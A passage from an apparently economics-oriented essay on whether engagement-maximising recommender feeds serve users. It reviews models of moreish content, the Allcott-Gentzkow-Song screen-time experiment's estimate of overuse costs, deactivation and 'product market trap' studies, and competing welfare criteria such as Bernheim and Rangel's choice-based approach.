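A platform can change p, q and v only indirectly, through things it observes, such as the topic, length or source of the videos. Each choice brings with it some hidden combination of p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the "content manifold". A platform that tests changes and keeps those that lengthen visits moves around this set without knowing which combination it has reached.

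In the table, the platform could vary only p. Raising p always lengthened the visit as long as the user kept coming, so engagement peaked just before she quit, where her gain reaches zero. A platform that maximised engagement perfectly would therefore leave her no better off than if the service did not exist.

Moreishness can be good for users, since videos that are hard to stop watching are often also more fun. Suppose that v = 2 + p, with W and q as before. The user is then best off at a p of about 0.68, where she sees 12 items and gains 14.7, compared with 10 at p = 0. But engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.95, where she sees nearly 30 items and gains nothing. Following engagement therefore helps her until p reaches about 0.68 and then harms her, but the platform's data look much the same before and after that point.

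Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span but a lower value. Padding can cause the second problem. If a platform replaces a short tutorial with a long-winded series, the value v might fall to 1.2 while the span q rises to 0.95. With moreishness p at zero, the user now watches 20 items instead of 10 and gains 4 instead of 10. This is not an internality, because each instalment is still worth more to her than her alternative and she is right to keep watching. She is worse off because the tutorial is worse. A platform that relies on engagement can therefore misjudge what benefits even users with perfect self-control, and the remedy for this is a better measure of quality.

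Engagement remains a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds a, and v always lies within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b · T* + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T* is the length of the visit that would be best for her. Suppose p is never above 0.1, v lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and her best visit is 10 items long. She then loses at most 1.2 units out of a possible gain of about 10. If p could be as high as 0.9, the same formula would allow a loss of more than 19, which is no guarantee at all.

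### Autoplay, breaks and menus

Autoplay raises p without changing the videos, because the next one starts before the reflective self can step in. How much harm this does depends on the videos. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how much autoplay increases the viewing of different kinds of video. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the platform should give less weight to the time people spend on it.

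A forced break works in the opposite direction. In the model, it is an item with little pull and little value that does not use up the user's interest. Mixing breaks into a feed makes its p, q and v weighted averages of those of the videos and the breaks. Suppose every tenth item, on average, is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1 that takes as long as a video. On the gossip feed, the visit shrinks from 19 items to about 15, breaks included, and the user's gain rises from 1 to 4.6. On a feed with p = 0 and q = 0.9, the same breaks reduce her gain from 10 to 8.9. Like a uniform soda tax, breaks leave people who make no mistake slightly worse off.

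With better timing, prompts could interrupt worthwhile use less often. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen prompt only after someone has used a chosen app for longer than an interval they set in advance. If they choose the interval well, the prompt appears after they have lost interest, so it doesn't interrupt anything worthwhile.

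Menus can help or harm users. Having to pick the next video interrupts the momentum of the last one, and a longer menu gives the reflective self better options. But each thumbnail is another chance to hook the impulsive self. If each of six thumbnails independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 74 per cent. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the menu that maximised engagement tended to be longer than the one that was best for the user. They also constructed a case where the engagement-maximising menu was shorter, because a user who fears getting stuck becomes choosier as the menu grows.

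### Ratings as a clue to what users value

A survey after each visit would quickly distinguish the gossip feed from the woodworking feed. Each item on the woodworking feed brings a net gain of 1, so a 5-item visit is worth 5 and a 30-item visit is worth 30. A visit to the gossip feed is worth 1 on average, whether it lasts 5 items or 30, because half of any extra viewing is unwanted and that loss cancels the gain from the other half. But platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to rely on engagement.

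Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, go further and try to estimate two hidden qualities of each item. Enrichment is the value the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. When choosing, the user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Her rating afterwards depends on a similar sum, with a weight f in place of c. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c for everyone, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75. A documentary with a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5 must then have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2. If c and f were equal, the two scores would be identical and the platform could not separate enrichment from temptation. In practice, the platform also has to estimate the weights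 from many choices and ratings.

The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. Suppose she would otherwise scroll through another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. Scrolling scores 4.75, so she turns down the documentary and gets an enrichment of 1. A science show with 6 of each scores 6, so she would watch it and get an enrichment of 6. But if she would otherwise revise for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, revising scores only 3.25. She would then watch the documentary instead and end up 2 worse off, so the platform would do better to recommend something less tempting or nothing at all.

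Recommending worthy items does little good if people don't watch them. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

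The method that Anwar and colleagues propose beat both, but the tests favored it. Besides running simulations, they tested it on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, and treated the resulting estimates as the truth when comparing methods. The results mainly show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The method also requires the platform to know how enriching its users' other activities are on average, perhaps from short surveys. Anwar and colleagues say that it suits YouTube or Netflix better than social feeds, where people take in each item almost as soon as it appears.

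### Return visits as a clue

Moreish content may lengthen visits but make people less willing to start them. Suppose W is spread evenly across users between 0.5 and 2, with v = 2 and q = 0.9. At p = 0, everyone visits and sees 10 items. At p = 0.9, only the 37 per cent of users with W below about 1.05 still visit, and they see 19 items each. The average session has almost doubled, which would look like a success to a platform that measured only the people who visited, but total viewing has fallen by 30 per cent.

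Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of visits to infer what each user values. They object that in the model above people either visit or quit, when in reality they come more often or less often. Instead they use a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The rate at which a user visits at a given moment is

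μ + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

where the sum runs over her past visits and s is the time since each one. The baseline rate is μ. A past visit triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through the value she got from it, and these effects fade at the rates b₁ and b₂. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on how well the items she saw match two hidden profiles, one of what hooks her and one of what benefits her. The method estimates both profiles and ranks items by the second.

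The method depends on impulse fading faster than value, so the decay rate for impulse, b₁, must be larger than the rate for value, b₂. In most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1. After one unit of time, the effect of impulse falls to 2 per cent of its initial strength and the effect of value to 37 per cent. If gossip brings a user back within hours but not days, while woodworking lessons still bring her back a week later, the method assigns more value to the lessons.

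Agarwal and colleagues prove that all these quantities can be recovered from enough data if the two rates differ. When they set the rates equal, the errors in both profiles were very high. The proof also assumes that what a user sees does not depend on when she visited before, which is unlikely to hold for a personalised feed that learns from every visit. They tested the method only on synthetic data. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits for a single simulated user, and a real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Fewer visits may be enough, and they suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users.

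A larger worry is that the method assumes users who keep coming back over the long term do so because they value what they get. If someone comes back for months out of habit, the method will treat the content that formed the habit as good for her. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive use, and they expect their estimates to reflect value better than engagement does overall, but not to be right for every user.

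Evidence on return times is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared sessions longer and shorter than five minutes and found that the median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter after the longer ones. The paper treats a quick return as a step towards retention. In a Hawkes model, a quick return could equally come from a burst of impulse that soon fades. The comparison was also not an experiment, so the difference may arise because heavy users have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them.

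### Does the reflective self decide to visit?

All three models assume that the user's reflective self has a fair idea of what she gets from the platform, but they rely on that self to different degrees. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the most. The reflective self need not know p, q or v, but she must correctly estimate what a visit is worth, and she must be the one who decides whether to visit. Agarwal and colleagues allow impulse to trigger some visits but assume that reflection shapes the long-run pattern. Anwar and colleagues allow temptation to influence even the choice between the platform and other activities, so they rely on reflection mainly in ratings and survey answers.

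The strong version is doubtful, because people often open apps out of habit. *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection* describes phone checking as a behaviour that a cue can trigger automatically and that can persist even when its drawbacks slightly outweigh its benefits. It adds that people can usually suppress such habits. Users may therefore have the ability to override the habit on reflection but seldom use it.

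Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed data from 1,039 users of the app one sec. When users try to open an app they have selected, one sec makes them wait, six seconds by default, and then asks whether they want to continue. Over an average of 13.4 weeks, users tried to open the selected apps less often and went ahead in a larger share of their attempts. This is what one would expect if many of the earlier openings had not been decisions. But everyone in the study had chosen to install one sec, so the results are weak evidence of how common such openings are among other people.

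A social media visit can also begin with a different purpose. *Days, Schedules, and Attention* cites earlier research in which people mostly opened their phones for messages or tools but often went on to social media, and in which 25.8 per cent of phone sessions ran longer than intended. In the two-selves model, the share of visits that overrun equals p. Setting p to 0.26 to match that finding would add only a third of an item to the average visit. But the 25.8 per cent covers all phone use, including checking a map, and real overruns may be concentrated in a few long evenings, which a constant p cannot represent.

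If the reflective self is misinformed or absent, the user loses the protection that quitting gave her. Suppose p is 0.95 on a feed with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. A well-informed user stays away. A user who believes that p is 0.8 expects to gain 6, so she visits, sees 29 items and loses 9. If she keeps making the same mistake, the platform's engagement and retention data will show long sessions and steady visits, but not her losses. A user can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a feed that would have benefited her by 9, because she expects p to be 0.95 when it is really 0.5.

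Even a well-informed user may struggle to improve her feed through her own behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start something and whose impulsive self decides how long it lasts. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but the service also offers a favourite singer who distracts her. She listens to the singer for ten songs at a time and to calm music for five. An algorithm that maximises listening will recommend the calm music only if she turns the singer down more than half the time, which means giving up songs she would have enjoyed. That sacrifice is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead, and users who don't will get the feed that maximises listening. In the model, she needs much less foresight if she can signal disinterest without leaving, even through an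 extra click that has no other purpose. Shirali's model requires more of the reflective self than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the user must understand how the feed learns from her as well as how much she values it.

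## How large the internality from social media is

The models in the previous section show how a user might lose by staying too long, but not how much real users lose. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates that loss with a field experiment on about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. The estimate is in dollars per hour of use, the unit needed to calculate a correction.

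### Payments and self-set limits

The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that logged which app was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these before the treatments began. Allcott and colleagues call this social media use, although it includes all web browsing on the phone and leaves out TikTok.

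For three weeks, a random quarter of participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps, up to $150. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. Their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less made people use them less later.

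Separately, a random 60 per cent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. They had no financial reason to use the tool, but 89 per cent set a limit tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

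People who always do what they planned have no reason to pay for a tool that can only stop them, so the demand for limits is the study's best evidence that people expect to use these apps more than they want to. Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, whose surveys guided them to choose limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. But the effect had barely faded six weeks after the last survey, and people who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

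### From minutes to dollars

To estimate the internality from these results, Allcott and colleagues use a model in which an hour on the apps is more attractive in the moment than it was in advance. They call this extra attraction temptation and write it as γ (gamma), in dollars per hour. A person with a γ of 1 uses the apps as if every hour were worth a dollar more than she judged in advance. The model makes similar predictions to present bias but is simpler to estimate. Its γ corresponds to b, the marginal internality in the soda diagram, provided that her advance judgement is the correct measure of what the hour is worth to her.

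In the simpler version of the model, daily use x in any three-week period is

x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p)/k

Here p is the price of an hour, which is normally zero, and s is the stock of habit left by past use. ζ (zeta) measures how much that habit adds to the appeal of another hour, and ξ (xi) covers everything else that makes the apps worth using. k measures how quickly the value of an extra hour falls as use grows. Four results from the experiment are enough to estimate the important parts of the model.

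| Result | Minutes a day | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction while payments lasted | 55.9 | A price of $2.68 an hour would cut use by one hour a day |
| Reduction in the next three weeks | 19.2 | About 34 per cent of a change carries over to the next period |
| Reduction from limits in the first three weeks | 24.3 | Temptation is worth $1.09 an hour |
| Underestimate of own future use | 6.1 | People fail to foresee $0.27 of that temptation |

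The third row converts minutes into dollars in the same way as the soda study. If a price of $2.68 an hour cuts use by 60 minutes a day, then cutting it by 24.3 minutes takes a price of $2.68 × 24.3/60, or $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would bring use down to the level people would have chosen in advance. Other ways of estimating temptation, including one based on what people would pay for the limits, gave figures between about $1 and $3 an hour.

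The last row measures naivety. The control group underestimated its future use by about 4 per cent, even though each survey had just reminded people of their recent use. By this measure they foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation. In the model, naivety has almost no effect on how long people use the apps. It could still explain why some people never look for a tool to limit their use.

Habit has a much larger effect. If someone permanently cuts her use by one minute a day, her habit weakens. The estimates imply that this reduces her use by another 0.49 minutes, which weakens the habit further. The total reduction is 1 + 0.49 + 0.24 and so on, or about 1.96 minutes. Removing temptation would therefore reduce use by 24.3 minutes at first and by about 48 minutes in the long run, which is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes. This is the basis for Allcott and colleagues' claim that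 self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

The 48 minutes are an extrapolation, and one result counts against it. If habit amplified the effect of limits as the model predicts, the reduction should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Most of their alternative assumptions gave larger effects than 48 minutes, partly because the main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation. They probably didn't, since many participants could extend a limit once they reached it. The safest reading is that the experiment directly showed overuse of about 22 minutes a day, and that the lasting figure could be twice that or more.

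Participants correctly predicted that the payments would keep reducing their use even after the payments ended. Someone who acted on that knowledge would have cut down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts that such a person would cut down by 16 minutes a day, but participants cut down by only about 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period. People seem to know that their use is habit-forming but to ignore this when they pick up the phone. If past use also directly makes later life better or worse, they presumably ignore that too, which would be a further internality. The experiment could not measure this effect, so the $1.09 does not include it.

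### Differences between users

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that overuse varies widely between participants. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for 32 per cent, including 13 per cent for whom they add more than 100 minutes. The researchers inferred this spread from how tightly people restricted themselves, so it is less precise than the estimate of the average.

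Participants also differed in how much they wanted to change their phone use. About 42 per cent wanted no change, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Someone who wanted no change would gain little from a correction aimed at the average user and might be worse off. But the two treatments improved an index of addiction questions and reported well-being two to three times more among participants who had shown more interest than average in cutting down.

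The brief also discusses how far the estimates apply outside the study. The experiment began in the first months of the pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more than before. But their answers about self-control in 2019 and 2020 were broadly similar, and the effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as the pandemic changed. The participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall, and they had all agreed to let researchers monitor their phones. Weighting the sample to look more like the population raised the estimated overuse, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as participants being more interested in their own screen time.

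Two other gaps are harder to fill. First, nobody in the experiment was under 18. Results for participants under 30 were close to those for the whole sample, but teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their lack of self-control, though they may also get more out of social media. Second, short videos have spread across all the large platforms since 2020. If they are more tempting than the posts they replaced, $1.09 an hour is too low for today's feeds.

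### What overuse costs, and what the apps are worth

The welfare loss is much smaller than you might expect from the number of minutes. The first minute of overuse causes almost no loss and the last causes a loss of $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is half of $1.09 an hour. Over 24.3 minutes a day, the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants were willing to give up for three weeks of limits. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues scale this loss up to 254 million American users and get about $20.3 billion a year.

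This calculation uses the 24.3 minutes that the limits removed at first, not the 48 minutes from the long-run model. Using 48 minutes would make the triangle about twice as large. Allcott and colleagues did not calculate a long-run loss, because that would require knowing how past use affects later well-being. After months of using the apps less, people might feel calmer, or they might miss their friends.

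A person can overuse something and still be much better off with it than without it. Suppose the value of extra time on social media falls in a straight line from the first minute of the day's use to the last, at the rate estimated from the payments. The first minute is then worth about $5.70 an hour, and the value reaches zero after about 129 minutes. By that point the user has gained about $6 for the day, and she loses 22 cents of it by staying another 24 minutes. The $6 is only an illustration, since nobody in the experiment turned down more than $2.50 an hour, but the real benefit would have to be far smaller for the loss from overuse to cancel it.

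Direct estimates also suggest that people value access to a platform far more than they lose by overusing it. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They measured how much people would need to be paid to deactivate a platform for a month, and made some of the offers real to encourage honest answers. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. By comparison, the loss from overuse in the 2020 experiment was about $6.70 a month across all six apps.

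Aral and colleagues estimate that each platform gives users in the United States between $53 billion and $215 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. The annual totals are less certain than the monthly ones, because someone who wants $101 to leave Facebook for one month may find a substitute and accept less to stay off it the next month. Even so, each platform's surplus is well above the $20.3 billion lost to overuse. For these users, an internality of this size supports reducing use somewhat but falls far short of justifying a ban.

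### What happens when people leave

In a study published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This cut their Facebook use by about an hour a day and improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The payments in the later screen-time experiment also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain from the payments came from better concentration and less distraction, and the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

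*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. The academics on the team were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text. The study recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. On each platform, about a quarter of the users received $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Comparing the two payment groups therefore gives the effect of five more weeks without the platform.

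Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result is less certain because it did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance once they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect came mainly from women aged 18 to 24, whose index improved by 0.111.

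These effects are small partly because people kept using their phones. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps. If TikTok or a news site is as bad for someone's mood as the app they left, switching to it will show no effect, even if both are harmful.

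Users may already have allowed for a change in mood when they chose to log in, so the change doesn't measure the internality. An internality can also leave mood unchanged, for instance if someone loses an hour of work by spending an extra hour online. The deactivation experiments are better evidence that people ask for substantial payments to leave platforms that, on average, make them feel slightly worse. One possible explanation is harm that users don't take into account, and another involves other people.

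### A trap that resembles weak self-control

The surplus estimates above assume that everyone else stays on the platform. A student who demands $50 to leave Instagram may want that much because she enjoys it, or because she would hate to be the only one of her friends who had left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed an experiment to separate these two reasons. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in three steps.

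First, each user stated the payment she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Next, she stated the payment she would need if the researchers also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate. Finally, she chose between no change and having every participating student deactivate, including herself, and the researchers measured how much she would pay or need to be paid for this collective deactivation. The researchers told students they would carry out a campus-wide deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university, and that one randomly chosen student's decision could then apply to everyone.

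The table gives the average four-week values from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). A negative value means people would pay to be rid of the platform.

| What people were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own access, with everyone else still on it (users) | $55 | $47 |
| Own access, with other students also asked to leave (users) | $39 | $37 |
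| The platform's presence on campus (users) | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform's presence on campus (users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

The first and third rows together give the value of being the only person on campus without Instagram. If a campus where nobody uses Instagram is worth $0 to the average user, one where everybody uses it, herself included, is worth −$6. She would need to be paid $47 to leave on her own, so being the only one off it must be worth about −$53. So she uses Instagram, though she would prefer that nobody on campus did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, a situation in which people choose to use a product that they wish did not exist.

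The harm here is an externality, because each student who joins makes staying away a little worse for the others. She also makes the platform more useful to those already on it, which is why the value of access falls from the first row to the second, when other students may leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the working paper that preceded the published article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) point out that even a student with perfect foresight and self-control could be caught in such a trap.

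She is making the best choice open to her while her friends keep using Instagram, but an observer could easily mistake her for someone with an internality, who fails to follow her own plan. She spends an hour a day on the app, tells a survey that she wishes she didn't, and opens it again the next morning. A personal time limit would only make her miss more of what her friends are talking about, unless they cut down too.

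What people will pay for helps to distinguish self-control problems, which create an internality, from social pressure to keep up with others. In the screen-time experiment, the limits applied only to the participant's own phone, so her friends could carry on as before. A student who felt trapped by social pressure but had no self-control problem would have no use for such a limit, so demand for the limits suggests an internality. Paying to have everyone leave is ambiguous, because it would free her from both the pressure to keep up and her own temptation. General complaints, such as wanting to spend less time on one's phone, are ambiguous because they could also reflect either problem.

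Both problems seem to be present among the students. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. For Instagram, 76 per cent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 per cent addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. Allcott and colleagues note in their 2026 brief that the two problems can also worsen each other. One person's overuse makes it harder for her friends to stay away, and their extra use then becomes a habit. Neither study measured this interaction.

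The trap result also has weaknesses. The participants were all college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than those of older adults. Many users declined to take part, often because of privacy concerns. In the 2023 working paper, the Instagram sample included only 25 people who did not use it, so the value that includes non-users is uncertain. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for those four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it, perhaps because some would like a shared month's break but would not want TikTok gone for good.

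As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps. Only 5 per cent of participants would have preferred a world without them, so general hostility to technology does not explain the students' answers about social media. The social media result weakens any claim that high individual valuations prove a platform is good for its users. Much of the $101 a month valuation of Facebook may be what people would pay to avoid being left out.

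### From whole apps to single posts

A recommender system decides which post a user sees next, not whether she uses Instagram, so an estimate averaged over six apps is only a rough guide for it. The model of the 2020 experiment assigns the same temptation to every hour, whether the user spends it looking at her sister's photographs, using a bank's website or reading arguments between strangers.

Participants in the experiment wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22 per cent on average, but they did not want to change their use of email, news or maps, and they wanted slightly more music and podcasts. If temptation differs this much between apps, it probably differs between the posts inside them. If $1.09 an hour is an average, every minute of viewing might carry the same internality, and changing the order of the posts would do nothing to reduce it. Or 20 minutes of each hour might carry an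 internality of $3.27 an hour and the other 40 none, and a platform could do a lot of good by showing less of whatever filled those 20 minutes. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot rule out that the temptation comes mainly from the time of day, and that almost anything on the screen at midnight would keep the user awake.

The same problem affects design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. A month earlier, the European Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. Neither decision includes an estimate of how much overuse any one feature causes. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones.

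The students' answers are weak evidence that short video may be especially addictive. Those who wished the platform did not exist were three times as likely to blame addiction for their use of TikTok as for their use of Instagram. But Instagram shows short videos too, the groups were small, and TikTok differs from Instagram in many other ways.

A more direct test would apply the logic of the 2020 experiment to one feature at a time. Researchers could switch autoplay on for a random half of a platform's users and measure how much longer they watch than the rest. They could also ask people beforehand what they would pay to have it on or off for the coming month, and carry out some of those choices. If autoplay adds ten minutes a day and people would pay to have it off, many of those minutes are probably overuse. If they would pay to keep it, autoplay has probably improved the service, and removing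 it for their own good would be a mistake.

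## Which of a user's judgements should count

The estimate of $1.09 an hour from the 2020 screen-time experiment counts as a cost only if the judgement people make in advance is the right one. An economist who instead trusted the judgement people make while using their phones could accept every number in the study and still put the internality at zero. Any estimate therefore depends on a welfare criterion, and economists and philosophers have proposed several.

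### One hour at midnight

Ruth, a nurse, plans at noon to be asleep by midnight, but at midnight she scrolls on her phone for an hour. As with the earlier late-night viewer, the hour brings 6 units of pleasure and 8 of tiredness. She counts only 4.8 units of the tiredness, so she acts as if the hour were worth 1.2. The internality is the gap between that figure and what the hour is really worth to her, so it depends on which of her judgements we use to determine that worth.

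In a survey about her feed, Ruth asks for more cooking and fewer arguments. She thinks of the late hour as the only part of the day that belongs to her, and she likes being someone who can waste it. At work the next morning she wishes she had gone to bed, but by Saturday she no longer minds. A researcher who messages her at random moments to ask about her mood records 6 units of pleasure during the hour and 5 units of low mood the next day.

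| Criterion | Evidence it uses | Value of the hour | Internality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | Her plan at noon | −2 | 3.2 |
| Unambiguous choice | Her choices at noon and at midnight | No verdict | No figure |
| Stated preference | Her survey answers | No verdict on the hour, but she wants different posts | No figure |
| Second-order desire | Which of her desires she endorses | Positive | Small or none |
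| Later regret | What she wishes afterwards | Negative the next morning, neutral by Saturday | Depends on the day |
| Measured well-being | Her reported moods | 1 | 0.2 |

A platform that relied on the judgement of a user's long-run self would estimate the internality to be sixteen times as large as one that relied on her mood would, even if both explained her scrolling the same way.

### The plan made at noon

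Economists who study present bias commonly give priority to a person's long-run preferences, which means keeping δ and setting β to 1 in the formula for present bias. They usually argue that Ruth would make the same plan at noon, the day before or a week ahead, and would choose differently only at the moment of temptation. People also make sacrifices to keep such plans, as participants in the 2020 experiment did when they gave up money to keep their time limits.

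The opposing case is that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance, a view Bernheim and Rangel (2008) mention in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. At noon, Ruth may not remember how tense she is after a shift. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't settle which view is right.

Planning ahead doesn't guarantee a neutral view either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Everyone was planning a week ahead, so a rule that favours plans over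 impulses wouldn't settle which plan should count. Ruth, too, might make one plan at noon and another at the end of a hard shift.

### What choices alone can settle

Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting a person's choices where they agree and accepting that there is no answer where they conflict. They describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options. The ancillary condition, d, is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that an outside planner would treat as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of choosing or the order of items on a menu. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.

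The analyst then selects the welfare-relevant domain, G, which contains the situations whose choices will count. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

for every (X, d) in G such that X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, the person never picks y when x is available. Ruth has three options tonight, and her ranking of them depends on when she chooses and on whether the app autoplays the next video.

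| Ancillary condition | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Bed | One hour | Three hours |
| Midnight, autoplay off | One hour | Bed | Three hours |
| Midnight, autoplay on | Three hours | One hour | Bed |

If G contains only the first two conditions, going to bed and scrolling for one hour are both unambiguously better than scrolling for three, but the criterion doesn't rank them against each other. If G also contains the autoplay condition, no option is unambiguously better than any other, because each is Ruth's first choice under some condition. If G contains only her choices at noon, the criterion gives the same ranking as the long-run self.

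Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never cycles, however erratic the choices are, and that no other criterion that always respects choice can rank more pairs of options. But anything a person chooses in a situation within G counts as a best option for her, in the sense that nothing else is unambiguously better. They also show that changing an ancillary condition without changing the options always has an ambiguous effect on welfare. If the order of posts in a feed is an ancillary condition, showing Ruth the same posts in a different order can't count as an improvement until somebody removes some of her choices from G.

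Present bias makes the criterion even weaker over long periods. If every choice counts, one course of life is unambiguously better than another only if it still comes out ahead when its delayed benefits are discounted by β again for each further period, while the other's are discounted by β only once. With daily periods, a β of 0.95 and no other discounting, a benefit 30 days away counts for 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent of its value, in the first course and 95 per cent in the second. Bernheim and Rangel say that the criterion may therefore be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving. It would probably not be useful for years of lost sleep either.

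So nearly everything depends on what goes into G. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to remove choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, but they want the reasons stated openly and based on objective criteria where possible. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that no one can tell from a list of choices which conditions are ancillary, so the analyst has to add a value judgement. The objection seems right, although Bernheim and Rangel largely accept it. Their method at least shows where the judgement enters, so two people who disagree about Ruth's feed can discover that they agree about three hours of autoplay and disagree only about the first hour.

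### Wanting to want, regretting and feeling

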